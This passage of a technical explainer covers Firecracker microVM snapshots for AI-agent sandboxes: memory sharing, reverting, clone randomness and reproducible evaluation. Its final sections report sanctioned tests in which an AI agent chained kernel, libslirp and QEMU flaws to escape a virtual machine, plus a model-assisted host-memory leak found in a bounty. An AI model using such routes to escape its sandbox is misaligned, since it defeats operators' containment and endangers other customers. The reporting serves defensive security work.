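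### Two hundred clones on one host

A made-up example shows how much memory sharing can save. Suppose a snapshot contains 512 MiB of memory, and a host runs 200 clones that each change 20 MiB of it. With copy-on-write, the host needs one copy of the original and 200 sets of changes:

512 + (200 × 20) = 4,512 MiB

If every clone had a full copy instead, the host would need:

200 × 512 = 102,400 MiB

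Sharing therefore reduces the requirement by a factor of nearly 23. The calculation assumes that the clones together read every page of the original, that the 20 MiB counts whole pages, and that unchanged pages are shared. It leaves out the disk cache and the memory used by Firecracker itself. Firecracker's limit for that memory is 5 MiB per microVM, so it would add at most 1,000 MiB to each total.

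The memory a host needs depends heavily on how much memory each clone changes. If the clones changed 300 MiB each, the host would need 60,512 MiB even with sharing. Unni found that a guest with 4 GiB of memory could use several GiB of the host's once it ran a compiler, a browser and other tools. If an operator fills a host assuming that every clone will stay small, the host can run out of memory when many agents start compiling at once.

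### Reverting by throwing away

To revert a microVM, the service ends its Firecracker process. The host's kernel frees the private pages, because no other process uses them. The service deletes the disk layer, and the next microVM gets a new one. The original memory file and disk are unchanged, since all the guest's writes went to the private pages and the disk layer.

The service doesn't need a record of what the commands did to undo them. Whether they deleted ten thousand files or hid a program in an obscure folder, all of the changes are in the private pages and the disk layer. Dong and colleagues note that two agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands, use Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, to reset a project's files between attempts, but this doesn't restore the state of running processes.

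Discarding everything in a microVM deletes any results the service did not copy out, along with any malware. If the service attaches an old disk layer to a new microVM, the old files return, but they no longer match the memory from the snapshot.

### How often to go back

Operators can choose how much work an agent does between restores. In the table, a session is a period of work for one user and may include several tasks.

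| When the service restores the snapshot | What the agent can still use | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Before every command | the conversation, plus any files the agent program copies back in | installed software, other files and running programs, after each command |
| Before every task | everything from earlier steps of the task | everything from earlier tasks |
| Before every session | everything from the whole session | everything from earlier sessions |
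| Never again, because the service pauses and resumes one machine | everything | nothing, so mistakes and malware remain too |

Restoring the virtual machine before every command gives the cleanest state but suits agents badly, because each restore erases the changes made by earlier commands. The model that had to predict molecular properties, for example, would have lost Java before it could use it.

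The operator can't always avoid this by installing everything in advance. *READIE* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code. In 30.8% of them, the agent used new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

A fresh machine for every task works better when the tasks are independent. But if the user asks for a correction an hour later, the agent may have to reinstall software and rebuild files. Keeping one machine for the session avoids this repetition, but any malware also stays on it.

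### Going back after a single command

Some systems save the sandbox before or after each command and restore a saved state only when necessary. This lets the agent keep its progress and still undo a bad step.

The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) saves and restores only files. It directly runs commands on a safe list, such as listing a folder, and blocks those on a destructive list. Before any other command, it copies the project's folder. If the command ends with an error, it restores the copy.

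Yan made 20 attempts in each of four categories: safe commands, destructive commands, failed changes and valid changes. The system handled all 80 correctly. With a 250 MB folder, installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but 6.51 seconds is 39% longer than 4.69.

More seriously, the system restores the files only after an error. If a poisoned package installs successfully, the system treats the change as valid and deletes the clean copy. It also doesn't restore running processes. Yan's method is useful against half-finished installations, but it offers little protection against malware or a command that does the wrong thing without failing.

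DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, restores both files and processes. It is meant for agents that try one approach, return to an earlier point and try another. Each step of this kind of search changed an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files, so copying the whole sandbox each time would mostly duplicate unchanged data.

When a command finishes, DeltaBox makes a frozen copy of the agent's process that shares the original's memory through copy-on-write. It also makes the current file layer read-only and puts an empty layer on top. To restore the saved state, it ends the current process, switches back to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so saving adds no noticeable delay.

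Dong and colleagues compared several methods by replaying searches for fixes to real software bugs. DeltaBox ran in a Firecracker microVM with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. These are the average times per save and return:

| Method | Save | Return | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | processes and project files inside a running microVM |
| E2B's software on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | the whole microVM |
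| CubeSandbox, another sandbox for agents | 840 ms | 644 ms | the whole virtual machine |
| Firecracker diff snapshots with a separate disk layer | 648 ms | 2,568 ms | the whole microVM |

These differences matter when an agent restores earlier states many times. An average search included about 26 saves and 28 restores. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B's software, but only 1–2% with DeltaBox. Restoring was slow with the plain Firecracker method because it had to merge a chain of diffs first.

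DeltaBox is much faster partly because it restores less. All attempts at a task share one guest kernel, and DeltaBox doesn't save that kernel or any files outside the project's folder. If a command gained root access and changed the kernel, the change would remain after every return to an earlier point. DeltaBox is therefore good for trying different solutions to one task, but a service still has to discard the whole microVM before giving the next user a clean one.

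### A fresh machine for every task

Early Firecracker documentation, with examples from version 0.23.0, gave a target time for a full restore of under 8 milliseconds on Intel processors and under 3 on ARM. The target was for a microVM with two virtual processors, 512 MB of memory, one disk and one network card. Later documentation leaves out the figures and links to the configuration files of the project's automated tests.

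Dong and colleagues measured 425 milliseconds for E2B's software, which is longer than that target, but their measurement continued until the agent in the restored guest responded. Waiting for that first response took 61% of the time, and restarting E2B's helper program took another 24%. The remaining 64 milliseconds or so is close to the 80 milliseconds E2B gives for starting a sandbox. The full 425 milliseconds is the relevant figure for an agent, because a microVM isn't useful until it can run a command.

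A snapshot can save even more time if it already contains the software a task needs. Sivaraman and colleagues studied this with Readie, which starts a new sandbox for each piece of code and normally destroys it afterwards. Importing each of three large Python packages took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, using files that Python had already prepared for faster loading. Restoring a snapshot with the package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Readie runs on gVisor containers, so these times don't apply directly to Firecracker.

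Putting every package into one snapshot would make it slow to restore. From tests with 50 snapshots, Sivaraman and colleagues derived this estimate:

start time = 0.32 s + (0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB) + time to import missing packages

A 200 MB snapshot that has every package the task needs would therefore take about 0.94 seconds. Adding a package to the snapshot speeds up the tasks that use it but slows down all the others. Readie therefore prepares a few dozen snapshots based on a large collection of past code, then chooses the one with the lowest estimated time for each new task.

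With 33 snapshots and 15 GB of storage, Readie started a sandbox in 0.77 seconds on average across 1,535 pieces of code. Loading packages from one large shared image took about 4.9 seconds, and installing them from scratch took about 17 seconds. On a separate collection of code that the researchers generated without reference to its training data, Readie averaged 1.86 seconds, and one start in twenty took more than 7 seconds.

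Faster starts shorten an agent's work less than these figures suggest, because much of the time goes into running the code. Sivaraman and colleagues replayed code that an agent had written for three sets of data analysis tasks. Readie cut the total time to start the sandboxes from 1.23 hours to 0.14, and the total time to start them and run the code from 4.40 hours to 3.35.

### Keeping one machine for a long session

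Some work doesn't divide neatly into tasks. Unni considered giving each sandbox a fixed lifetime, but found it hard to say when an agent is finished. The agent may have stopped to ask the user a question, or be partway through an eleven-day job. Unni wanted users to be able to return months later and find the same programs still open.

Unni's system takes a snapshot of an idle sandbox, removes the sandbox from its host and restores it when the user returns. Pausing the microVM would not free the host's memory. A full copy of a sandbox with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk could require moving 144 GiB each way, so the system stores only the chunks that differ from the original. This lets it keep many inactive sessions without reserving a host for them.

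When snapshots are used this way, the service restores the latest state, including everything the agent has done, whereas a revert would restore the clean state from before the agent started. A user who suspects that something has gone wrong needs a snapshot from before the problem began, and has to know when that was.

Taking the microVM off the host may not be worthwhile for shorter waits, such as waiting for a model's reply. Tide, the system of Wu and colleagues, leaves the microVM running and takes back some of its memory. Tide puts the agent program and each command the agent runs into separate regions of the guest's memory. The host can move the agent program's region to disk while the program waits, and can discard a command's region once the command and all its processes have ended.

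Wu and colleagues replayed six tasks with each of three agent programs in Firecracker. Tide used 34% to 45% less memory than ordinary Firecracker, not counting what the microVM occupied at the start. The agent programs took 1% to 5% longer with Tide, mainly because the host had to read memory back from disk.

To achieve this, Wu and colleagues had to change the guest's kernel, Firecracker and the way agent programs run their commands. They also added a virtio channel through which the guest reports memory that the host can take back. An operator who uses Tide to run hostile code would therefore have one more device whose requests Firecracker must check.

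## What a restored run repeats, and what still varies

Restoring the same snapshot before every task gives each task the same starting point. People who test agents want this as much as people who worry about malware, because they need every attempt at a problem to start the same way. But two runs that start identically can still end differently, and they can also share values that should differ.

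### The same start

Clones of a snapshot are guaranteed to be identical only at the moment their virtual processors resume. At that moment, they have the same bytes in memory, the same files on disk and the same processes, each stopped at the same instruction. Their processor registers also match, as Brooker pointed out in 2022. If a Python program was halfway through a loop when the operator took the snapshot, it is halfway through that loop in every clone.

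There are small exceptions. Firecracker writes one new number into the guest's memory during a restore. According to its documentation, it also does not restore the contents of its metadata service, a small store the host can use to give the guest information such as its name. The operator has to refill the store for each clone and may put different data in it.

The guarantee also depends on the snapshot files staying unchanged, and Firecracker checks very little of this. Around version 1.5, it checked the small state file against a 64-bit checksum, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate editing, and it did not check the memory or disk files. An operator who wants to be sure that today's run starts from last month's state has to verify all the files separately.

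Finally, a restored copy is exact only if the Firecracker version that made the snapshot saved everything that matters, and some versions didn't. Until Firecracker 1.16.0, snapshots on Intel and AMD processors left out some of the registers through which KVM and the guest communicate. Around version 1.5, Firecracker saved only the lower 128 bits of any register on ARM. Newer ARM processors have longer registers for calculations on many numbers at once, and a program that was using them could fail after a restore. Few sandboxes will have run into either problem.

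### Why the results differ

The clock causes differences between runs almost immediately. Unless something corrects it, every run from a June snapshot begins on the same date in June, even if the run takes place in December. The guest may then reject certificates that websites have renewed since the snapshot, because they appear not to be valid yet. Correcting the clock fixes this but makes every run start at a different time, so a test with a hard-coded expiry date can start failing once that date passes.

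Firecracker 1.16.0 added an option that moves the guest's clock forward during the restore. The same release fixed a bug in the monotonic clock, which programs use to measure elapsed time and enforce time limits. On Intel or AMD hosts running Linux 5.16 or later, this clock could jump forward during a restore by all the time since the snapshot. A time limit set before the snapshot could then expire immediately, and the jump would have been larger the later the snapshot was restored.

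Clocks also drift while a guest is running. *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications* (Orlenko, 2026) describes a test by Prisma, a company that hosts applications in Firecracker microVMs. Prisma kept one microVM awake for about six hours, read its clock every five minutes, and found that it drifted by 13.75 milliseconds an hour. That is too little to matter for a short task. But after an eleven-day job like the one Unni had in mind, the clock would be about 3.6 seconds off, which could cause a service that accepts only recently signed requests to reject the job's requests. Prisma now corrects its guests' clocks using the host's clock, which a guest can read in microseconds without using the network.

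Thread timing varies too. When each virtual processor runs depends on the host's scheduler and its other workloads. The first clone on a host may also have to wait for memory pages that are already loaded when later clones run. These delays can change the result of a program with a race condition, where the result depends on which of two threads acts first.

If a service restores the snapshot on a different processor model, the guest runs at a different speed, which changes the timing again. Calculation results can also change slightly, because numerical libraries often choose between versions of their code based on the processor's features. A library that chose a version before the snapshot keeps using it, and may crash if the new processor lacks the necessary instructions. Operators can make different models look more alike with a CPU template, a Firecracker setting that hides some of the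 processor's features from the guest. Even then, Firecracker can't support some moves, such as restoring an ARM guest on a host with a different version of ARM's interrupt controller.

Websites and package registries also change between runs. A website may have updated the table that a command downloads, or may reject the request because too many clones have already sent one. From the same snapshot, a command that installs jscrambler without naming a version would have installed an ordinary release on July 10, 2026, and could have installed the poisoned one on July 11.

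Runs can also differ because a program that requests random numbers from the guest's kernel after the restore should get different ones in every clone. These numbers can affect how the program shuffles its data or which test cases it tries.

The model usually runs outside the microVM, so the snapshot doesn't contain it. Model services normally choose each token partly at random, and even with random sampling turned off, small differences in the order of the servers' calculations can change a token. One different command early in a session can produce a different error message, which leads to another different command. For agents that work for dozens of turns, the model's output is probably the largest source of variation.

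### Ten passes in a row

Suppose a test fails in 1 of 20 runs because of thread timing. If the runs are independent, the probability that it passes ten times in a row is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If an agent assigned to repair this test made no effective change and ran it ten times from the same snapshot, it would still have a 60% chance of seeing only passes. It would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ten passes in ten runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any failure rate up to about 26%.

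A snapshot can also make runs less independent than they look. Suppose the test's result depends only on the seed, a random number generator's starting number, and 1 in 20 seeds makes it fail. If the program chose its seed before the snapshot, all ten clones share it, so they all pass or all fail. The chance of ten passes is then 95%, and the evaluator learns no more from ten runs than from one.

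### Values that clones should not share

In that example, the shared seed only misleads an evaluator. It does more damage when a program uses random numbers to tell users apart or keep something secret.

Consider a small web service that gives each visitor a four-digit session identifier. Its generator keeps one number in memory. To produce the next identifier, it multiplies that number by 137, adds 59 and keeps the last four digits. The operator starts the service, which seeds its generator, and takes the snapshot when the number is 7314. The first identifier after any restore is then:

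137 × 7314 + 59 = 1,002,077, which gives 2077

| | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|
| Number in memory after the restore | 7314 | 7314 |
| First session identifier | 2077 | 2077 |
| Second session identifier | 4608 | 4608 |

Real generators use far larger numbers and better formulas, but they are just as predictable to anyone who knows the number in memory. If both clones store their sessions in one database, a visitor to clone B may end up in the session of a visitor to clone A. The AWS slide deck *#snapsafety* (2024) gives a similar example in which several clients change database entries under the same supposedly unique identifier.

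The repetition also weakens secrets, because a command in one clone can read the random number generator's state from that clone's memory and work out what the other clones will generate. The microVM boundary does not prevent this, because the command never has to cross it.

An old edition of Firecracker's documentation, from around version 0.24, describes a restored microVM as secure if the operator takes a snapshot, ends the original microVM and restores the snapshot only once. If the original continues, or a second microVM starts from the same snapshot, the documentation describes them all as insecure. Ending one before starting the next doesn't help, since both may have used the same values. By this standard, a service that starts every task from one snapshot is insecure unless it has a remedy for the repeated values.

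A repeated random number can do little harm in a sandbox that draws a chart and disappears, but much more in one that creates an encryption key, a password or a customer's account number.

### Two proposals from 2021

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), by Brooker and colleagues at AWS, proposed two additions to Linux that would let programs handle the problem themselves.

The first, MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, lets a program mark part of its memory, which the kernel wipes when it suspends the machine. A random number generator whose state is blank after a restore has to get a new seed before it can continue. This method is hard to get wrong and keeps the marked data out of the snapshot, but it suits only data that the program can recreate.

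The second, SysGenID, is a counter that changes whenever the machine resumes from a snapshot. A program stores the last value it read and compares it with the current one before using anything that must be unique. Developers can keep the program's memory and choose what to replace, but they have to add the check in every place that needs it.

A simpler approach is to store no random state and get each random number from the kernel. This is slower, and it works only if the state of the kernel's generator differs between clones.

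All these approaches leave a gap between creating a value and using it. If the operator takes the snapshot after a program has checked the counter and created an identifier, but before the program sends it, every clone will send the same identifier.

The proposals didn't quickly solve the problem in practice. According to *#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022), a talk by an AWS engineer, Linux had a way to notify the kernel of a restore by then, but still had no way to notify ordinary programs.

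### VMGenID, step by step

The Virtual Machine Generation Identifier, or VMGenID, is an imitated device that holds a random number of 16 bytes. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* and Chalios's slides describe what happens during a restore:

1. Before the virtual processors resume, Firecracker writes a new random number to an agreed place in the guest's memory.
2. Firecracker sends the guest an interrupt as notification, and the virtual processors resume.
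3. The guest's kernel handles the interrupt and compares the new number with the old one.
4. If they differ, the kernel mixes the new number into its random number generator and reseeds it at once.

From then on, the kernel's generator gives each clone different results. The kernel treats the number as unique but not secret, so it relies on the number to make the clones' results differ but not to make them hard to guess.

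According to the UAPI Group's specification *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the device's generation ID changes when somebody restores or copies a virtual machine. The ID stays the same when the machine pauses, reboots or moves to another host, because none of these creates a second copy of the machine.

Support depends on the version of Linux in the guest:

| Linux version in the guest | What it does |
|---|---|
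| before 5.18 | ignores the device |
| 5.18 | reseeds after a restore, on guests that use ACPI, the usual way for Intel and AMD machines to describe their hardware |
| 6.8 | also sends programs a message once it has reseeded |
| 6.10 | also supports guests that use DeviceTree, the equivalent that Firecracker uses on ARM |

These are the versions in which the features first appeared in standard Linux, but operators often run older kernels with newer features added. At the end of 2024, the newest guest kernel Firecracker supported was 6.1, so anyone who wanted VMGenID on ARM had to add the newer driver to it.

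The version number alone doesn't prove that the mechanism works, either. The release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0 describe an error in the device's hardware identifier that stopped the driver from attaching correctly on kernels before 6.10. The kernel in an affected guest may never have reseeded. An operator should check that the driver has found the device, and ideally restore two clones and compare their random numbers.

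Even when everything works, the virtual processors resume briefly before the kernel reseeds its random number generator. Chalios warns that until then the generator produces identical results in every clone. *Entropy for Clones* describes a less serious problem in kernels from 4.8 to 5.17, which mix timer readings and, where available, the processor's own random numbers into the results. But the Firecracker project considers it unclear whether this is enough for security, and advises operators to assume that it isn't.

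With Linux 6.8 or later, a program can wait for the kernel's message before it requests random numbers. With earlier versions, the safest method is for a privileged program to give the kernel fresh random data and trigger a reseed before any of the customer's code resumes. This prevents that code from requesting random numbers before the reseed, but slightly slows the restore.

The kernel also creates an identifier each time it boots. All clones share the same one because none of them has booted separately, and some software may use it to tell machines apart. The operator can cover it with a different value. Linux systems may also store a random seed for the next boot in a file on disk, which the operator should delete before taking the snapshot.

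### Generators inside programs

VMGenID reseeds only the kernel's random number generator. Many programs take one seed from the kernel and then generate their own random numbers, because this is faster. In the session example, the web service still has 7314 in memory and still issues 2077, even if the kernel's state is completely fresh. In *acpi*, the change that added VMGenID to Firecracker's documentation, Chalios warns that identifiers, stored random numbers and cryptographic tokens also remain the same in every clone.

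A newer device, VMClock, lets programs detect a restore themselves. Firecracker changes the device's counter before the virtual processors resume, so the new value is already in place when the first instruction runs after a restore. A program can read the counter directly from shared memory, without waiting for the kernel to handle an interrupt. This is similar to the idea behind SysGenID. Firecracker added VMClock in version 1.15.0, in March 2026, though at first the device provided no time information, despite its name.

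Itazuri (2026, *ptp*) proposed the matching change to Linux, and the Linux developers accepted it in February 2026. The change lets a guest distinguish a restore from a move to another host. After a move, the guest only needs to correct its clock, but after a restore it should also replace identifiers, reset network connections and reseed its random number generators. Firecracker's developers have added the change to the kernels they recommend, so operators with older guests can use those (Chalios, *docs*).

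The counter helps only if a program or library uses it, and it doesn't protect a value when the snapshot falls between the value's creation and its use. Chalios argued in 2022 that no mechanism that reacts after the restore can help with an operation already under way. The proposed solution was to control when snapshots happen. Software in the guest would first shut down the network, so that no half-finished message could leave the machine, and the host would then take the snapshot. After a restore, each program would replace its unique values and report that it was ready, and the network would restart only after all of them had reported.

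### What AWS tells its customers

AWS follows a similar order in Lambda MicroVMs, but leaves much of the work to the customer. The service sends requests, called hooks, to the customer's program at fixed points. If the customer enables the `/ready` hook, AWS waits for the program to answer before taking the snapshot. The `/run` hook comes after each restore, and the program can use it to replace any identifiers, seeds and tokens from the build.

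The microVM counts as running only after the `/run` hook succeeds. If the hook fails or takes too long, AWS may end the microVM. This default is sensible because a microVM that couldn't replace its unique values shouldn't serve anyone. However, background processes in the snapshot also resume, and one could use an old value before the hook finishes.

AWS recommends cryptographic random number generators that take their randomness from the kernel, such as the standard ones in Node.js and in Java 11, Python 3.12 and .NET 8 or later. Python's ordinary `random` module instead seeds itself once and then continues from its own state.

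Model-written code uses that module often enough for the distinction to matter, but a Python process started after the restore gets a new seed from the kernel. The danger is in processes that were already running when the snapshot was taken, such as a web server or an open Python session waiting for an agent's code. Operators especially like to include these processes in the snapshot because they take time to start.

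OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, keeps its own random number generator. AWS supplies a patched, snapshot-compatible version in a ready-made container image and as a separate package. Customers who build on another image have to install the package themselves. Anyone who runs Firecracker without AWS's service has to find all such libraries themselves.

### What an evaluator has to record

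An evaluator who wants others to repeat an experiment has to record much more than the name of a snapshot.

| What to record | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Checksums of the memory, state and disk files | shows whether the run really had the same start |
| Versions of Firecracker, the host's kernel and the guest's kernel | they affect what a restore preserves and how the guest reacts to it |
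| Processor model, CPU template, number of virtual processors and load on the host | they affect timing and sometimes calculations |
| The guest's date at the start, and whether anything corrected it | certificates, expiry dates and schedules depend on it |
| Random seeds, and whether programs chose them before or after the restore | clones may share them |
| Exact package versions, with copies of the packages | public libraries change |
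| Network replies, or the fact that the network was off | websites change |
| The model's exact version, its settings, the prompts and the agent program's version | they determine which commands the model writes |
| Every command with its output, time limit and exit status | shows where two runs began to differ |
| The number of runs, including failures | a single pass says little about a test that fails occasionally |

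A later version of Firecracker may not be able to load the snapshot files, so the evaluator should keep the Firecracker program and the instructions for building the snapshot along with them. Rebuilding the snapshot gives a similar machine but not an identical one, because the build may fetch newer packages and will create new random values.

Some remedies for problems with clones make runs harder to repeat. A fixed seed makes a data analysis easier to repeat, but it would be dangerous in a program that creates passwords. The evaluator can set a seed for the analysis after the restore without changing the kernel's random number generator, so keys and tokens still differ in every run.

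Replaying recorded searches, as Dong and colleagues did, keeps the model's varying output from affecting the results, so it works well for measuring how fast a sandbox saves and restores. A replay can't measure how often an agent succeeds, because that depends on the agent's choices. Measuring success requires letting the model write new commands on each run, then reporting the number of successful runs and the total.

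## Flaws that let guest code reach the host

Restoring a snapshot gives each task a clean start only if the host is clean too. After a guest escape, in which code in a guest reads the host's memory or runs on the host, operators can no longer assume the host is clean. In October 2026 a security researcher published a flaw that allowed a guest escape, and Vercel confirmed that the flaw had exposed host memory on its live Firecracker sandboxes.

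### Where a guest can break through

A guest can attack only the host software that handles something the guest controls. This includes the VMM's emulated devices, KVM, and the other parts of the host kernel that process guest data the VMM passes on, such as packets sent to the tap.

| Where the flaw is | What an attacker can gain at worst | What is still in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An emulated device | the VMM process | the jail, the system call filter and the host's kernel |
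| KVM | the host's kernel | nothing on that host |
| The host's networking or storage code | the host's kernel | nothing on that host |

The jailer protects the host from a Firecracker process that an attacker has taken over. It does little when the faulty code is in the host's kernel, because the kernel enforces the jail from outside it. Many flaws give an attacker less than the worst case in the table. For example, the attacker may only be able to cause a crash or leak a few bytes.

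Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero showed in 2021 that a flaw in KVM can let a guest take over the host even if the VMM has no mistakes. The flaw, CVE-2021-29657, was in the code that lets a guest on an AMD processor run its own virtual machines, and it gave the guest control of the host's kernel. Only a few recent versions of Linux had the flaw, and hosts that didn't let guests run virtual machines were safe from it. The kernel's developers had fixed it before Wilhelm published his findings.

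### Firecracker's own record

Firecracker has had few numbered vulnerabilities, and only two of the main ones could have helped a guest escape. Both were in emulated devices.

CVE-2019-18960 was a bug in how Firecracker's vsock device checked the locations and lengths in the guest's descriptors. It let a hostile guest read and write some of the Firecracker process's memory just past the guest's own. It affected only microVMs with a vsock device, in versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0. Versions 0.18.1 and 0.19.1 fixed it.

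CVE-2026-5747, which AWS announced in April 2026, was an out-of-bounds write in the PCI bus code, so it affected only microVMs with a PCI bus. AWS said only that the flaw might let a guest run code on the host. In a well-configured jail, that code would have started with the limited privileges of the Firecracker process. AWS released fixed versions.

Two flaws from 2020 affected only availability. One let heavy incoming traffic freeze a guest's network, and the other let the serial console use up host memory. Exploiting the jailer flaw of January 2026 required access to the host.

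This is a good record for a program that has run strangers' code since 2018. It also shows that the danger lies in features the designers added after the first release, which include both the vsock and the PCI bus. It is harder to judge how many flaws remain, since a short list can mean that a program has few flaws or that few people have looked for them. In the summer of 2026, two companies arranged for people and models to search for flaws much more thoroughly.

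### Three attacks on a QEMU machine

The security company Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes asking the model to break out of the kind of virtual machine Dinaburg normally uses as a sandbox. To succeed, the model had to read a particular file on the host.

The target was a QEMU virtual machine with KVM, not Firecracker, on a development computer with an AMD Zen 3 processor. The host ran Debian 12, an older release of a Linux distribution that favours stability over new versions. Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's protections against processor side channels.

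The agent program ran on the host and reached the guest over a remote connection. Dinaburg chose this setup because a failed attempt might crash the guest, and planned to check any successful attack for cheating. The setup made the test easier than a real escape in one respect, because the agent kept its notes and progress when the guest crashed, and Dinaburg restarted the computer when the whole host locked up. In such a crash, an agent inside a hosted sandbox would lose any work it had not stored elsewhere.

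About an hour into the first attack, the host froze. The agent had found that the host's kernel still had Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw made public a few weeks earlier, and had written its own attack code because nobody had published any that worked. Dinaburg counts this as an escape and has no doubt that the agent would have got the code working with more revision. But the attack only crashed the host, so the test demonstrated two complete escapes and one probable one.

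Dinaburg then installed the newest kernel that Debian 12 offered. The agent turned to libslirp, a library that gives QEMU guests a network connection. Debian's version still had a known flaw, CVE-2026-9539, and a second bug that the library's developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem. Together the two bugs let the agent read and write memory on the host, and Dinaburg calls the rest of the escape trivial.

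For the last attack, Dinaburg built the newest libslirp and a version of QEMU with only the necessary features. The agent worked for about twelve hours. It tried the host's printing service, which also had a known, unfixed flaw, but a Linux access control system blocked it. It tried to read host memory through processor flaws, but that was too unreliable. It then combined three previously unknown flaws with one that Linux developers had already fixed. Debian's kernel still lacked that fix because nobody had recognized the bug as a security issue. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* places the bug in KVM. At least one of the three new flaws was in QEMU, whose developers had received a report of it but had not fixed it when Dinaburg wrote.

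| Attack | Where the flaws were | What the agent reached | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape | the host's kernel | a frozen host | a newer kernel |
| libslirp | QEMU's networking library | the host's memory, then the host | a newer libslirp than Debian 12 supplied |
| Four flaws together | included QEMU and KVM | the host | for three of them, no fix existed yet |

Antipov (2026) says in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that Firecracker withstood a similar test a month before the October disclosure. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says more cautiously that Firecracker "provided some containment" but that vulnerabilities remained. Neither account describes an escape from it. Trail of Bits recommends specialized systems like Firecracker, along with restricted access to the virtual machine and fast patching.

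Vercel describes a test with a similar outcome. Its chief technology officer used an openly available model without safeguards to test the company's sandbox. The model examined the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for experiments, and wrote a program that looks for bugs by feeding malformed input to software, but it didn't escape.

Tests like these show that escaping from Firecracker wasn't easy for those models in the time they had. They can't rule out that an escape exists, and within weeks a researcher working with another model found one.

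### Vercel's challenge

Vercel invited outside researchers to attack its sandbox from August 18 to September 1, 2026, through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs. Vercel offered $1,000 to $5,000 for low-severity flaws and $25,000 to $50,000 for critical ones, with the maximum reserved for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. It set aside up to $1 million, and the challenge would end early if that money ran out.

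Researchers could earn a payment from Vercel by getting from the microVM to the host, reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox, or defeating the firewall. Escaping only from the container inside the microVM earned nothing. Researchers also had to demonstrate the attack on a running sandbox, not just argue from the source code that it would work.

That rule makes the results more convincing than the usual claims about isolation, but it also limits what a customer can conclude from them. A researcher who suspected a flaw but couldn't exploit it within two weeks had no reason to report it, and attackers have no such deadline.

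Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai made the most important finding, which earned $50,000, according to Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*. Vercel's own report on the challenge, cited in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), states that no participant demonstrated reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. Vercel pays for what a flaw makes possible, so the researcher didn't need to look for customer data to earn the money.

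### PwnEscape

According to the kernel maintainers' record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), the flaw is in the host's IPv4 code, so even a careful review of KVM or Firecracker would not have found it. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called it a previously unknown flaw in KVM when he confirmed the discovery on October 3, as Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported. Wallen still described it that way on October 22.

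The flaw concerns checksums, the numbers that let a receiver detect damage to a packet. Calculating them takes time, so a guest can send a packet with its checksum unfinished and specify where the host should write the result. Firecracker passes the packet to the tap, and the host's kernel may then complete the checksum. The kernel didn't check that the position the guest gave was outside the packet's IPv4 header, so it could overwrite part of a header it had already checked. Later code relied on the altered header.

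According to The Hacker News, Yibelo used this to do three things, but did only one of them on Vercel's own servers:

| What the attack did | Where Yibelo showed it |
|---|---|
| Read host memory, about 32 bytes for each packet | Vercel's production sandboxes, confirmed by Vercel |
| Crash the host and every sandbox on it | the researcher's own machines, set up to match Vercel's |
| Run code as root on the host | the researcher's own machines |

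Yibelo wrote that the last result was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". On November 8, the Russian news site OpenNET reported a further demonstration in which pwn.ai used the flaw to escape a Firecracker virtual machine and run code as root on the host. This removes most of the doubt about whether the full attack works against Firecracker, but it isn't evidence that anyone has taken over a commercial service.

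Thirty-two bytes is very little, but a guest could repeat the leak for as long as it could send packets. If every packet returned different bytes, reading one mebibyte would take:

1,048,576 ÷ 32 = 32,768 packets

A guest can send that many within seconds. Limiting its network speed would slow the leak without stopping it. The possible damage depends on what the host keeps in the affected memory. Vercel's firewall, for example, can add passwords and keys to outgoing requests on the host, so these secrets never enter the microVM. That protects them from code in the guest, but not necessarily from code that can read the host's memory.

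The kernel maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. They classed it as local, meaning that the attacker must already be running code on the machine, in this case inside a guest. That requirement lowers the risk for most computers, but not for a sandbox service, where every customer can run code in a guest.

As of October 15, The Hacker News had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Intruder, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, traces the flaw to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008, ten years before Firecracker.

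Yibelo said that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model, did most of the reasoning. The researchers directed the investigation, challenged the model's findings and tested the interesting ones on their own systems, so this was not an agent escaping by itself. But a sandbox can also run commands written by the same model.

The fix, by Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat, checks the position in five places in the networking code before the kernel finishes a checksum. Tsirkin describes it as an extra layer of defence. Rejecting such packets when they enter the kernel would be better, but that "needs more work", according to the record. Operators who installed the October fix therefore also need the later one.

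### Does a small monitor make the difference?

Dinaburg's test is good evidence for using a small VMM. Two of the three attacks used flaws in QEMU or libslirp, and Firecracker contains neither. Trail of Bits, quoted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), argues that an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much code to attack, and that even a display adds to it. A Firecracker guest has no display. The flaws in Firecracker's own devices that could have helped a guest escape also came with added features, which fits this argument.

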